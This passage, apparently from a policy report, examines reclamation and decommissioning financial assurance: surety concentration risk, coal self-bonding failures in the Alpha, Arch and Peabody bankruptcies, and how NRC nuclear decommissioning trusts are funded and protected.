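These sums are tiny compared with the $7.8 billion in surety bonds that American coal regulators held that year. A surety must be licensed in the state where the mine is, and regulators can check whether it is on the Treasury Department's list of approved companies. In earlier work on other kinds of environmental cleanup, GAO rated the financial risk of surety bonds as low to moderate. That rating seems about right for an ordinary default by a single operator.

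The risk is greater when one surety guarantees much of an industry. Auditors for the West Virginia legislature reported in 2021 that one insurer, Indemnity National, backed about two-thirds of the state's coal reclamation bonds. West Virginia held $802 million in surety bonds in 2017, two-thirds of which would be more than $500 million. Indemnity National had also guaranteed the mines of ERP Environmental Fund.

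A surety normally survives a default because most of its other customers are healthy and because it can pursue the failed company for repayment. But if its customers are all coal companies and the price of coal collapses, several may default at once, and their promises to repay the surety will be worth little. The surety may then fail too, leaving operators that have not defaulted without bond coverage. Those operators would have to find a new surety during the downturn or stop mining.

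*Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* argues that the move to renewable energy could bankrupt fossil fuel companies nationwide, make their cleanup due sooner, and destroy the financial assurance behind it, all at the same time. The severity would depend on how quickly demand for fossil fuels falls and how varied the sureties' other business is. A large insurer that also guarantees highways and hospitals could absorb losses that would ruin a surety specializing in coal.

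Regulators could limit the share of bonds that any one surety provides, but this only works if other sureties are willing to provide the rest. In West Virginia, a strict limit might have left some operators without a bond. Frontier AI developers could also find few willing sureties, and the same few might guarantee all of them. The regulator would then need to check each surety's total exposure to AI as well as its credit rating.

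### Why regulators accept low bonds

Suppose a struggling operator has a $2.5 million bond on a mine that would cost $4 million to reclaim. If the regulator demands another $1.5 million and the operator pays, the public is fully protected. If the demand bankrupts the operator, the regulator immediately faces a $1.5 million shortfall, and people will blame the regulator for closing the mine. If the regulator does nothing, the operator may earn enough to reclaim some of the land, or it may fail later and leave a larger shortfall.

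Waiting is sometimes the better choice, but regulators have reasons to wait even when it isn't. A mine brings jobs and tax revenue now, while a shortfall may not appear until a different official is in charge. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* calls this a "temporal externality," in which the operator benefits now and the cost comes later. The delay also makes a low bond easy for politicians to defend, because for years it seems to cost nothing.

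The mining and drilling industries argue that higher bonds have economic costs. According to the Bureau of Land Management, commenters on the 2024 increase said that many small operators might be unable to get the larger bonds, which would reduce production and hurt local economies. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the federal government, highlighted these concerns in its summary of the proposal to reverse the increase. In its study of West Virginia coal, Marshall University also expected larger bonds to hurt small producers most.

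The premium is usually a smaller burden on the operator than the collateral. At a rate of 2 percent, raising a statewide bond from $25,000 to $500,000 would increase an operator's annual premium from $500 to $10,000. But a surety that doubts the operator's credit will charge more and may want collateral. If it asks for half the bond amount, the operator must set aside $250,000 that it could have spent on drilling or plugging old wells. An operator with a few aging wells may not have the money, and putting it out of business could orphan the wells the bond was meant to cover.

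Sureties can guarantee only so much relative to their own capital, and some won't bond coal mines or old oil wells at any price. If many states raised their bond requirements at once, operators would compete for the same limited supply of bonds, and premiums could rise even for careful companies.

These are good reasons to raise existing bonds gradually, but much weaker reasons to let a company open a new mine or drill a new well with a small bond. If a company can't afford to guarantee the cleanup before it starts, regulators can refuse the permit without leaving an orphaned site behind. A project that is profitable only because the public may end up paying for reclamation probably shouldn't go ahead.

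There is also some evidence that operators can afford more security than the industry says. After Pennsylvania corrected its calculations, it obtained the extra security for all but two of its mines, although GAO doesn't report whether any operators closed as a result. In Texas, many small oil companies left when the state began requiring bonds, but far fewer of the departing companies orphaned their wells, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms.

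Raising bonds gradually creates a political risk that the increase will be cancelled before it takes full effect. BLM gave existing leaseholders more than three years to meet the 2024 minimum for lease bonds, which would have spared many of them a sudden demand for cash. A year before that period ended, BLM proposed to cancel the increase.

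## Coal self-bonds and the bankruptcies of 2015 and 2016

A self-bond is backed only by the coal company that issues it, so the regulator may collect nothing if the company fails, whereas a reclamation bond that is too small still covers part of what the regulator needs. By 2015, Wyoming and several other states held self-bonds from Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, the three largest coal companies in the country. All three filed for bankruptcy within eight months.

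### The test for a self-bond

SMCRA lets a state accept a self-bond from a company with a history of solvency and continuous operation, and leaves the details to OSMRE. The agency's 1979 rule limited a company's self-bonds to one-sixth of its net worth, which was close to the ratio sureties used, and required the company to give the regulator a mortgage or other security worth at least as much as the bond. Mining associations sued, and after a settlement in 1981 OSMRE suspended most of the rule. The replacement, OSMRE's *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* (1983), dropped the security requirement and raised the limit to a quarter of net worth.

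The 2023 edition of the federal regulations, on the government website govinfo, contains the same test. The company, or a parent that guarantees its promise, must have operated for at least five years and meet one of three conditions:

- a credit rating of A or higher from Moody's or Standard & Poor's on its latest issue of debt
- a tangible net worth of at least $10 million, with satisfactory ratios
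- fixed assets in the United States of at least $20 million, with the same ratios

Net worth is what a company owns minus what it owes, and tangible net worth leaves out assets like goodwill and patent rights. To satisfy the ratios, a company must have liabilities of no more than 2.5 times its net worth. Its current assets, meaning cash and whatever it expects to turn into cash within about a year, must be at least 1.2 times the bills due in that time. Whichever condition the company meets, its self-bonds for coal mines can't total more than 25 percent of its tangible net worth in the United States.

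Suppose a coal company has $7 billion of assets, all tangible and in the United States, and owes $5 billion. Its net worth is $2 billion, and its liabilities are 2.5 times that. It can self-bond for up to $500 million. OSMRE expected that a net worth four times the size of the bond would leave enough money for reclamation even if the company went bankrupt.

But the cushion disappears if the assets lose 29 percent of their value. If they lose 40 percent, they sell for $4.2 billion. Suppose the company owes $4 billion to lenders with a claim on its mines and $1 billion to other creditors, including $500 million to the regulator. The lenders take the first $4 billion, and the other creditors share the remaining $200 million. The regulator gets $100 million, or 20 cents on the dollar.

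One commenter on the 1983 proposal called its criteria "foolhardy" because they did not set any assets aside for reclamation. The commenter cited the Blue Coal Company, which had gone bankrupt and would probably have met the criteria. OSMRE conceded that a regulator would probably be an unsecured creditor in a bankruptcy and might not recover the full amount. It replied that large, established companies seldom failed, and that regulators would see from the ratios that a company was weakening while it could still get a surety bond.

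OSMRE took the ratios from the Environmental Protection Agency's rules for hazardous waste sites and loosened them slightly, partly to fit what was normal for coal companies. It also wanted a test that states could apply without hiring financial analysts. These choices were understandable in 1983, when OSMRE was mainly worried about individual companies failing, but they offered less protection against a decline of the whole industry.

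### Why failing companies passed

A regulator could be relying on accounts more than a year old. After accepting a self-bond, it could require new financial information once a year, within 90 days of the end of the company's financial year. In early March 2016, the regulator's latest annual figures might therefore be from December 2014. Peabody's net worth fell 68 percent during 2015, from $2.73 billion to $870 million. OSMRE's *Petition To Initiate Rulemaking* (2016) found that some companies had qualified only months before filing for bankruptcy, in part by submitting year-old data.

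Net worth also depended on how much a company thought its coal was worth. The 1983 rule excluded unmined coal from "fixed assets" because it is hard to sell and its value depends on the market, but not from tangible net worth, which determines the 25 percent cap. Cohn (2018), in *Now Is the Time to End Self-Bonding*, a report for a network of Western community groups that opposed the practice, pointed out that companies do not typically adjust the book value of their assets when the market falls.

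Peabody cut its valuation of its land and coal from $10.3 billion to $3.8 billion when it left bankruptcy. Companies revalue everything at that point, and the coal market had changed, so the cut doesn't prove that the earlier figure was $6.5 billion too high when regulators relied on it. But a much smaller error would have mattered. Peabody valued its mines, land and equipment at $9.26 billion at the end of 2015, and if that was 10 percent too high, the company had no net worth.

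According to Cohn, the parent companies of Arch and Peabody did not pass the test, so the companies qualified by using mid-level subsidiaries as guarantors. Suppose a subsidiary owns $4 billion of mines and owes $1 billion. Its net worth is $3 billion, so it can guarantee $750 million of self-bonds. Its parent owns nothing else and has $2.8 billion of its own debt. The group is therefore worth only $200 million, which would support at most $50 million of self-bonds, and only if its ratios were acceptable.

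The subsidiary looks financially sound because the debt is on its parent's books. That gives the regulator little protection if the parent's lenders can also claim the subsidiary's assets. Cohn found that both companies had pledged these subsidiaries as collateral for the parents' debts, and the subsidiaries entered bankruptcy along with their parents.

The balance sheet that Peabody Energy (2016) published two months before its bankruptcy shows how far the parent was from passing:

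| Peabody's parent company | Federal limit | End of 2014 | End of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liabilities ÷ net worth | At most 2.5 | 3.8 | 11.6 |
| Current assets ÷ current liabilities | At least 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| A quarter of net worth | Cap on self-bonds | $682 million | $217 million |

The last row is only a rough guide to the cap, because it includes Peabody's Australian mines as well as its American ones. Still, the company had more than $1.1 billion of self-bonds. The parent failed both ratios more than 15 months before it filed for bankruptcy, so regulators would have had the warning OSMRE wanted if they had applied the ratios to the parent.

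OSMRE had said in 1983 that regulators could refuse a company that met the minimum criteria if they had other reasons to doubt it. But its officials told GAO that it would be hard to reject a subsidiary over its parent's financial trouble, because the regulations tied eligibility to the company that applied. OSMRE also suspected that some states had accepted self-bonds simply because a company met the minimum criteria.

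The 25 percent cap was hard to enforce across state lines. A company with a net worth of $2 billion could self-bond for up to $500 million in total. If it asked three states for $400 million each, each request would fall below the cap, but the total would be $1.2 billion. State regulators generally looked at a company's activities in their own state, according to the Interstate Mining Compact Commission, and might not know what it had promised elsewhere.

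### Alpha

In May 2015 Wyoming decided that Alpha no longer qualified to self-bond and ordered it to replace $411 million of self-bonds covering two large mines, Eagle Butte and Belle Ayr. A company in this position normally has 90 days to find another form of security. If it doesn't, it must stop mining and start reclaiming the land.

Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August without having replaced the self-bonds. It cited the demands from Wyoming and West Virginia among its reasons. The next month, Wyoming agreed to let it keep mining. In return, the state got a "superpriority" claim for $61 million, which it would collect ahead of other creditors if the company closed down and sold its assets. The state kept its claim for the rest of the $411 million, but at a lower priority.

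The agreement gave Wyoming no money, and the $61 million was only 15 percent of the self-bonds. Governor Matt Mead defended it in a statement archived by Vote Smart, *Governor Mead Announces Agreement Protecting Wyoming in Alpha Bankruptcy*. He said the alternative would cost jobs and leave taxpayers to pay for reclamation.

OSMRE told Wyoming in January 2016 that Alpha might be breaking the state's rules by mining without enough bonding, and the federal government later found that the state had failed to require adequate security, according to WQBE's *Alpha Natural Resources Bankruptcy Plan Hits a Snag*. Alpha wanted to transfer its Wyoming mines to a new company, Contura Energy, which would need the federal coal leases. The Interior Department threatened to block the lease transfers unless someone replaced the self-bonds, according to the Casper Star Tribune's *Contura acquires Wyoming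 assets after Alpha's bankruptcy emergence*.

As a result, Contura agreed to cover the full $411 million with surety bonds or collateral, and Alpha left bankruptcy in July 2016. OSMRE officials told GAO that Alpha's replacement bonds were in place about 17 months after Wyoming's original order.

West Virginia objected to the sale of Alpha's better mines to Contura because it threatened to leave Alpha with most of its cleanup obligations in the state and too little money to meet them. Alpha agreed to post another $100 million in bonds, according to West Virginia DEP's *DEP Reaches Agreement in Principle with Alpha Natural Resources*. In November 2016, four months after leaving bankruptcy, Alpha disclosed $100 million of expenses it had not accounted for, and West Virginia sued. In the settlement, Alpha pledged its headquarters, appraised at $6.3 million, as collateral, according to the American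 Bankruptcy Institute's summary, *West Virginia Regulators, Alpha Settle Bankruptcy Suit*.

West Virginia still held $140 million of self-bonds in 2017, according to GAO. The state had described Alpha as its last self-bonded coal company, so most of these were probably Alpha's.

### Arch and Peabody

Arch filed for bankruptcy in January 2016 with about $6 billion of debt and $485.5 million of self-bonds in Wyoming. Its mines there included Black Thunder, one of the largest coal mines in the world. Wyoming soon reached a similar agreement with Arch, for a priority claim of up to $75 million. A state spokesman told the Associated Press (*Wyoming, Arch Coal reach bankruptcy bonding deal*) that the arrangement would help keep the mines open and routine reclamation going. The chairman of a landowners' group called the deal "cynical collusion."

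Peabody Energy had the most self-bonds. In its annual report for 2015, published shortly before it filed for bankruptcy, the company warned of substantial doubt about its ability to stay in business. The steps it was taking to survive included maintaining its self-bonds or replacing them on reasonable terms. States had accepted the self-bonds because Peabody was supposed to be financially strong, and now the company needed them to keep doing so to avoid running out of cash.

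Peabody Energy filed for bankruptcy in April 2016. In July, it announced agreements with Wyoming, New Mexico and Indiana over its self-bonds, which it put at about $1.14 billion (Peabody Energy, 2016). Peabody set aside $200 million for priority claims by the states, out of an $800 million loan that lenders had provided to keep it running during bankruptcy. Each state's share depended on how much of the self-bonding it held. Wyoming could collect up to $127 million on self-bonds of $726.8 million, New Mexico up to $32 million and Indiana up to $17 million, according to Christie (2016). The bankruptcy court approved the agreements in August.

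| Company | Bankruptcy filing | Self-bonds | Priority claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Wyoming only | August 2015 | $411 million | $61 million | 14.8% |
| Arch, Wyoming only | January 2016 | $485.5 million | Up to $75 million | 15.4% |
| Peabody, all states | April 2016 | $1,140 million | Up to $200 million | 17.5% |
| **Total** | | **$2,036.5 million** | **Up to $336 million** | **16.5%** |

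OSMRE (2016) used a total of about $2 billion for the three companies' self-bonds, which matches the table, while Cohn gave $2.3 billion. The difference seems to be mostly Alpha's self-bonds outside Wyoming. Insurance Journal (2016) reported from securities filings that Alpha had about $676 million in self-bonds overall, $265 million more than in Wyoming alone. Adding that $265 million to the table's total gives $2.3 billion. OSMRE did not publish a breakdown, so it may have reached its figure differently. Cohn's total uses slightly different estimates, of $655 million for Alpha and $1.2 billion for Peabody.

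### The regulator's dilemma

Wyoming faced the same choice as any regulator when a struggling operator's bond is too small, but on a larger scale. Enforcing the 90-day rule would have cut off Alpha's mining revenue, while a surety bond would probably have required Alpha to post collateral. According to Arch's bankruptcy filings, its sureties held collateral worth 9 to 45 percent of the bonds they wrote. At those rates, Alpha would have needed to set aside $37 million to $185 million while it was running out of money.

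Suppose that enforcing the rule would have closed Alpha for good and left Wyoming with nothing, a shortfall of $411 million. Suppose also that if the state let Alpha keep mining, the company had an even chance of recovering and replacing its self-bonds. If it failed, Wyoming would collect its $61 million and be short by $350 million. The expected shortfall from waiting is then $175 million, or $195 million if further mining adds $40 million to the cost of reclamation. Both figures are below $411 million, so on these assumptions Wyoming was right to wait.

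The calculation depends on whether the company would really close, which is hard for a regulator to judge. Wyoming Public Media (2016) reported that Peabody told the bankruptcy court it could not keep operating its mines if it had to secure the full amount. As Cohn argued, the threat of liquidation gave all three companies leverage because the states would have had to pay for the cleanup. But liquidation would probably have hurt the lenders too, so they had a reason to find more money if a regulator insisted.

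The Interior Department had more leverage than Wyoming because the new owner of Alpha's mines needed federal leases, and Interior could withhold its approval of the transfer without ordering a working mine to close. A regulator in this position can get real security from a weak company by waiting until the company needs something from it. But this depends on luck, and Wyoming had no guarantee in 2015 that Alpha would last long enough to propose a sale.

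Peabody's self-bonds would have been easier to replace earlier. At the end of 2015, the company had $1.2 billion in cash and available credit. Replacing all its self-bonds would have tied up about $513 million, even if sureties had asked for 45 percent collateral. This would have strained its finances and might have brought the bankruptcy forward, but Peabody could probably have replaced at least some of the bonds. A rule based on the parent company's accounts could have started the replacement a year earlier still, although some sureties may already have been unwilling to take on a large coal company.

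Regulators could also avoid a single large demand by requiring a company to replace its self-bonds in stages as its finances weaken. Under the federal rule, a company that fell just below one of the ratios had to replace all of them within 90 days. A state that doubted the company could do this had a reason not to examine its accounts closely.

### Replacing the self-bonds

All three companies reorganized and kept mining, and their reorganization plans committed them to replacing their self-bonds. Arch agreed to provide collateral for its future cleanup costs (Insurance Journal, *Arch Coal Agrees to Fund Mine Cleanups to Exit Bankruptcy*, 2016). Peabody arranged $1.26 billion in third-party bonds and put $14.5 million into Indiana's bond pool, according to ABI.

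One of Peabody's financial advisers told the bankruptcy court in March 2017 that the collateral sureties wanted and the annual cost were both lower than management had assumed. Cloud Peak Energy, another Wyoming coal company, replaced its self-bonds in 2016 without going bankrupt. Its sureties first asked for collateral worth 15 percent of the bonds, then cut this to 5.5 percent in October 2017.

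Collateral of 15 percent on Alpha's $411 million would have been about $62 million. That would have supported a surety bond guaranteeing the whole $411 million, while Wyoming's priority claim, for almost the same amount as the collateral, protected only $61 million.

These terms don't show that the companies could have bought surety bonds cheaply in 2015. Cloud Peak attributed its lower collateral to better conditions in the coal industry and at the company itself. Peabody's bankruptcy had also given it a chance to reduce its debts, and a surety will naturally charge less after its customer's other creditors have taken losses.

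The sureties may also have been too optimistic. Cloud Peak filed for bankruptcy in May 2019, less than two years after they reduced its collateral. But by then Wyoming held the sureties' guarantees instead of Cloud Peak's own promise, so it depended on the sureties' solvency rather than the company's.

The threat of having to replace self-bonds may also have sped up reclamation. Fortune (2016) reported that Peabody planned to reshape 400 acres of old pits at its Rawhide mine in Wyoming in 2016, three times its annual average for the previous three years. Peabody had also agreed with the three states to aim to reduce its outstanding bonds. A self-bonded company pays no premium and has no collateral to get back, so it normally gains little from finishing reclamation early. Once Peabody expected to pay for its bonds, it had a reason to reduce them by reclaiming land sooner.

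By early 2018, self-bonds in Colorado, New Mexico, North Dakota and Wyoming had fallen to $577 million, from about $2.6 billion in 2015. Most of the remaining self-bonds came from electric utilities and power cooperatives, such as PacifiCorp and Basin Electric, which generally had better credit ratings than the coal companies that had stopped self-bonding. The utilities and cooperatives also earn revenue from selling electricity, so a collapse in coal prices is less likely to ruin them.

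### Was self-bonding as risky as it looked?

The coal industry argued that regulators were trying to solve a problem that did not exist. The National Mining Association's *Environmental Groups Fabricate a Problem to Justify an Agenda* (2016) said that no coal company had tried to abandon its reclamation commitments because of bankruptcy. Opponents of new federal rules also warned that making companies buy other kinds of bond would further strain an already struggling industry.

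Peabody added that its bonds greatly overstated what it owed. It had about $1.46 billion of self-bonds and surety bonds for reclamation, but its accounts showed an American reclamation liability of only about $450 million. The bond calculation assumed that every mine closed at once and that outside contractors did the work, while the accounts assumed that Peabody would do the work itself over the planned life of each mine. Peabody was typically spending about $20 million a year on reclamation.

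Both figures can be right, but the lower one, $450 million, assumes that Peabody stays in business. A bond has to cover reclamation if the company fails, so $450 million would be the wrong amount for a bond even if it was an accurate estimate of what Peabody expected to spend.

GAO was more concerned about what would have happened if one of these companies had liquidated. The state would have had to pursue its money through the bankruptcy court and might have recovered little or none of it. GAO had already found, in earlier work on environmental cleanup, that self-bonds carried a relatively high financial risk for the government and needed more oversight than other forms of security. It made its recommendation to Congress because of this risk.

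The Bureau of Land Management had already done this for metal and other hardrock mines in 2001, after a series of bankruptcies. It reasoned that a company strong enough to self-bond should have little trouble getting another kind of security. This is a good argument against self-bonding, because without it strong companies only have to pay a premium and perhaps post some collateral, while weak ones can no longer rely on a promise they may be unable to keep.

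The three cases are weak evidence that self-bonds are safe, even though the companies kept working on their land during bankruptcy and Wyoming did not have to pay to reclaim their mines. The companies were in the same industry and recovered in the same market, so their experiences were not independent. Federal officials also had to intervene to get Alpha's Wyoming self-bonds replaced. If coal prices had stayed low for another two years, the same priority agreements might have left the states with 15 to 18 percent of what the companies had promised.

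### The rules since 2016

In March 2016, the environmental group WildEarth Guardians petitioned OSMRE to tighten the test. Under its proposal, both the applicant and its ultimate parent would have to qualify, neither could have been bankrupt in the previous five years, and the 25 percent cap would be based on the parent's net worth. The National Mining Association objected that excluding companies for a past bankruptcy would violate federal bankruptcy law, which forbids governments to discriminate against bankrupt companies.

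In August 2016, without waiting for a new rule, OSMRE urged states to check immediately whether self-bonded companies and any guarantors still qualified. It also advised them not to accept new self-bonds until the coal market had stabilized, which it thought unlikely before 2021. The advice was not binding, since SMCRA lets each state decide whether to accept self-bonds.

The next month, OSMRE granted the petition but decided to write its own, broader rule. It was considering regular reviews of a company's finances, an independent check of its annual reports, and tests of its future prospects. It also wanted to deal with companies that had used the same small set of assets as collateral for several obligations. One option was to require some collateral that the company had not pledged to anyone else.

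After the change of administration in 2017, the Interior Department reviewed rules that might burden energy producers. That October, OSMRE withdrew its advice to the states, and Interior announced it was reconsidering whether to change the bonding rules. By then the largest coal companies had replaced most of their self-bonds, so there was less pressure to change the rules, but the federal test that had let these companies qualify for self-bonding was still in place.

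Some states went further. Colorado had stopped accepting new self-bonds by August 2016, and Virginia later stopped accepting them altogether. Wyoming, which had held more of them than any other state, tightened its rules in 2019, relying less on the federal balance-sheet ratios and more on credit ratings, which agencies can change between annual reports. A rating can still lag behind a company's problems, but an analyst has at least considered whether the company will be able to pay its debts.

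The earlier replacement of Alpha's self-bonds soon proved important at the Eagle Butte and Belle Ayr mines. Contura had sold both mines to Blackjewel, in what Cohn described as a distressed sale. On July 1, 2019, Blackjewel filed for bankruptcy and abruptly shut them down. Wyoming had not yet approved the transfer of the mining permits, so Contura was still responsible for reclamation and its bonds still covered the land. Eagle Specialty Materials took over the mines that autumn and reopened them.

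Contura had a reason to help find a new owner, because its sureties could have billed it for any reclamation they funded. If Alpha's old self-bonds had still been the only security, Wyoming would have had only a promise from a company that had already gone bankrupt once. Many of Blackjewel's mines in Appalachia went unsold, and regulators there had to rely on the surety bonds being large enough to cover reclamation.

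Federal law still allows self-bonding. Congress has not adopted GAO's suggestion, and an online copy of the federal regulations, CustomsMobile's *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations*, still listed the self-bonding section when checked in January 2026. A state without stricter rules of its own can therefore accept a healthy-looking subsidiary's guarantee without checking whether the subsidiary's ultimate parent would pass the test, much as it could before Peabody's bankruptcy.

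## How nuclear operators set aside money for decommissioning

When Peabody went bankrupt, the states that had accepted its self-bonds had to bargain for a share of whatever it still owned. The owner of an American nuclear plant usually has to put cleanup money in a trust it doesn't control, so the money should remain available if the owner goes bankrupt. At the end of 2024, the trusts for the country's 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion, according to *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Reports* (Kock, 2026), a paper for the heads of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

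The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required financial assurance for decommissioning since 1988. The main rule, 10 CFR 50.75 (*Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*), sets a minimum amount for each reactor, lists the acceptable ways to provide it, and requires operators to report on their progress. The NRC defines decommissioning as reducing the radioactivity at a site until the agency can end the license. The minimum therefore excludes the cost of demolishing uncontaminated buildings and storing used fuel. It is also separate from operators' accident insurance.

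### A formula from 1986

The minimum depends on the type of reactor and its thermal power, which is the heat it produces and is roughly three times its electrical output. Most American reactors are pressurized-water reactors, which keep the water in the core from boiling. The rest are boiling-water reactors, which send steam from the core straight to the turbine. That contaminates more equipment, so they cost more to dismantle. With P as the thermal power in megawatts, the minimum in January 1986 dollars is:

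| Thermal power | Pressurized-water reactor | Boiling-water reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 3,400 megawatts or more | $105 million | $135 million |
| 1,200 to 3,400 megawatts | $(75 + 0.0088P) million | $(104 + 0.009P) million |

A reactor below 1,200 megawatts counts as 1,200. The operator brings the result up to date every year by multiplying it by at least

0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B

where L, E and B show how many times higher the costs of labor, energy and waste burial are than in 1986. The weights are the approximate shares of these costs in the original estimates. Government price statistics supply L and E, and the NRC publishes B in a regular report, most recently by Short and Toyooka (2025), in *Report on Waste Burial Charges*.

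The Palisades plant in Michigan has a pressurized-water reactor of about 2,565 megawatts, so its minimum in 1986 dollars is 75 + 0.0088 × 2,565, or $97.6 million. The table uses the end-of-2025 factors from Holtec Decommissioning International's *Report on Status of Decommissioning Funding for Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2026).

| Cost | In 1986 | Multiplied by | At the end of 2025 |
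|---|---|---|---|
| Labor, materials and services | $63.4 million | 3.52 | $223.2 million |
| Energy and transport | $12.7 million | 2.91 | $36.9 million |
| Waste burial | $21.5 million | 12.405 | $266.3 million |
| **Total** | **$97.6 million** | | **$526.4 million** |

Burial has grown from about a fifth of the total to half, so the minimum now depends heavily on what a few disposal sites charge. For most pressurized-water reactors, the burial factor B fell from 13.711 in 2022 to 12.405 in 2024, mainly because a site in Utah lowered its fees. The drop in B alone cut the Palisades minimum by $28 million. Texas plants have lower minimums because they can use a cheaper site. In the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report*, the minimum is $416 million for each reactor at Comanche Peak in Texas and $549 million for each of the equally large reactors at Vogtle in Georgia.

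The yearly adjustment keeps the NRC's required amounts in line with prices, whereas the Bureau of Land Management left its oil and gas bonds at the same dollar amounts for over sixty years. But the adjustment doesn't correct the original estimates of the work involved. If engineers in the 1980s underestimated how much contaminated concrete a plant would contain, the formula still includes that error.

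### How a trust grows

Vogtle's third reactor began commercial operation in 2023 and has a license until 2062. At the end of 2024 its trust held $38.6 million, or 7 percent of the minimum, with about 37 years to collect the rest. If the operator pays in the same amount each year, after inflation, the fund at shutdown will be

fund = A(1 + r)ⁿ + C × [(1 + r)ⁿ − 1] ÷ r

where A is the present balance, C is the yearly payment, r is the return above inflation, and n is the number of years. The yearly payment needed to reach $549 million depends strongly on r:

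| Return above inflation | Yearly payment |
|---|---|
| 0% | $13.8 million |
| 2% | $8.7 million |
| 5% | $3.1 million |

An operator would like to assume a 5 percent return, because it could then pay in much less now. If the fund then earned only 2 percent, it would hold about $248 million at shutdown, less than half the minimum. The NRC therefore lets operators assume no more than 2 percent above inflation, unless the authority that sets their electricity prices has approved a higher rate. If the investments earn more than assumed, the operator can count the actual gains and pay in less later.

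Vogtle's owners expect to have much more than the minimum. The projected balance for the third reactor at shutdown is $996 million in 2024 dollars, according to the NRC's table.

Trusts can own shares as well as government bonds, so their value moves with the markets. The operating reactors' trusts grew from about $67 billion at the end of 2022 to $84 billion at the end of 2024, and a bad year could reverse much of that gain. After the 2008 crash, the NRC asked the owners of 26 reactors how they would make up apparent shortfalls. Most of those plants had years left for their trusts to recover, but a plant close to shutdown would not have had that time.

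### Who may pay gradually

An operator may fail before it has finished paying into its trust, so the NRC doesn't let it rely on gradual payments alone unless customers will almost certainly keep supplying the money. The operator must either recover the cost through regulated electricity prices or receive a "non-bypassable charge," which customers pay regardless of which company sells them electricity. Customers in Texas pay such a charge for the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, even though the state has a competitive electricity market. The state's utility commission approved a yearly contribution of $20.1 million, according to RTO Insider's *Decommissioning Fund for Comanche Peak Tops $1.3B*.

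Operators without such customers must deposit enough at the start or combine a trust with a guarantee for the shortfall. The guarantee can be a surety bond, a letter of credit, insurance or a promise from the parent company. The NRC also accepts some long-term contracts in which electricity buyers agree to pay for decommissioning even if the plant stops running. Federal agencies that own reactors only have to state that they will obtain the money when they need it.

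Under the rule, a surety bond must renew automatically unless the surety gives at least 90 days' notice that it won't renew. If the operator doesn't find an acceptable replacement within 30 days of the notice, the surety must pay the full amount into the decommissioning trust before the bond expires. The NRC doesn't have to prove that the operator has defaulted to get this payment. A surety therefore can't drop a weakening company and leave the regulator with nothing, as long as the surety itself is solvent.

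A parent company's guarantee resembles a self-bond, since it is only a promise from within the same corporate group. But the test is stricter. The parent's tangible net worth generally has to be at least six times the amount it guarantees, compared with four times for a coal self-bond. An operator with a majority owner also can't guarantee its own costs, which rules out the method Arch and Peabody used to qualify for self-bonds.

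The NRC still allows guarantees to cover most of the cost in some cases. Fermi 1, a small reactor in Michigan that closed in 1972, had $3.1 million in its trust at the end of 2024 and $27.5 million of work left, according to the table for closed plants in the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report*. Its owner, DTE Energy, covers the gap with a $35 million guarantee. The public therefore depends on DTE's solvency for nearly 90 percent of the cost, though the risk looks small because DTE is a large utility and the sum is modest.

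### Keeping the money out of reach

The trustee is usually a bank, and the operator's lenders generally can't claim the money it holds. For operators that aren't regulated utilities, the rule also bars the trustee from investing in the shares or debt of the operator or any other reactor owner. Otherwise the trust could lose its value in the same crisis that ruined the operator.

Two large bankruptcies tested this protection. FirstEnergy Solutions, which owned four reactors in Ohio and Pennsylvania, filed in March 2018. Pacific Gas and Electric, which owned Diablo Canyon in California, filed in January 2019 because of its wildfire liabilities. Both companies reorganized, and their creditors did not take the decommissioning trusts. The NRC did not need to negotiate a priority claim like the one Wyoming got from Alpha.

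Under the federal regulations on eCFR, the operator can withdraw money only for legitimate decommissioning work and must leave enough in the trust to put the reactor in a safe condition if something unexpected happens. Before the plant closes, the operator can spend 3 percent of the formula amount on planning.

The NRC does not check most of this spending in detail. In 2023 and 2024, its inspectors found that trusts at four plants had paid a total of $266,000 for activities unrelated to decommissioning. The agency's inspector general then hired the accounting firm Crowe to examine the NRC's oversight. The resulting report, Nuehring's *Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight* (2025), found that the NRC's financial reviewers mainly checked whether a trust held enough money and rarely used their power to make spot checks. The $266,000 is small compared with trusts worth hundreds of millions of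 dollars, but inspectors came across the misuse during routine visits, so it is a poor guide to how much went unnoticed.

### What counts as a shortfall

Operators of running plants report on their trusts every two years, and every year once they are within five years of closing or involved in a merger. If the NRC finds a shortfall, the operator has until the next report to correct it. Three Exelon reactors in Illinois had shortfalls in the 2015 review and met the minimum by 2017, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2018).

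In the latest review, which used balances from the end of 2024, the NRC found no shortfall at any of the 94 operating reactors. It also accepted the funding of all 23 closed reactors, whose trusts held about $11.5 billion.

A trust can pass the NRC's test even if it is expected to hold less than the required sum when its reactor closes. The NRC expected the Perry plant in Ohio to have $652 million at shutdown, against a minimum of $697 million. Perry could pass because the trust keeps earning returns during dismantling. If the operator spends the money evenly over seven years, the average dollar stays invested for three and a half, which at a 2 percent annual return adds about 7 percent, just enough to cover the shortfall.

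Whether the NRC finds a trust adequate can depend heavily on how long the operator will wait before dismantling the plant. At Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, the operator estimated that decommissioning would cost $921 million, while the NRC projected that the trust would hold only $415 million at shutdown. An operator that uses its own cost estimate can count investment returns through a long period of safe storage, when the plant is left standing under guard. At 2 percent above inflation, $415 million would take about 40 years to grow to $921 million.

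The formula allows credit for investment returns only for the first seven years after shutdown. It gives about $550 million for Beaver Valley 1, and a trust of $415 million would fall well short of that even with the credit. The operator may therefore find it easier to meet a much higher estimate if the work happens late enough. The public gets a more realistic cost estimate but has to rely on decades of investment returns to cover it.

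### Does the formula ask for enough?

In 2012, GAO compared the formula with operators' own cost estimates for 12 reactors. The formula covered 57 to 76 percent of the estimated cost for five reactors and 84 to 103 percent for the other seven. GAO criticized the NRC for saying that the formula would provide the "bulk" of the money without defining "bulk."

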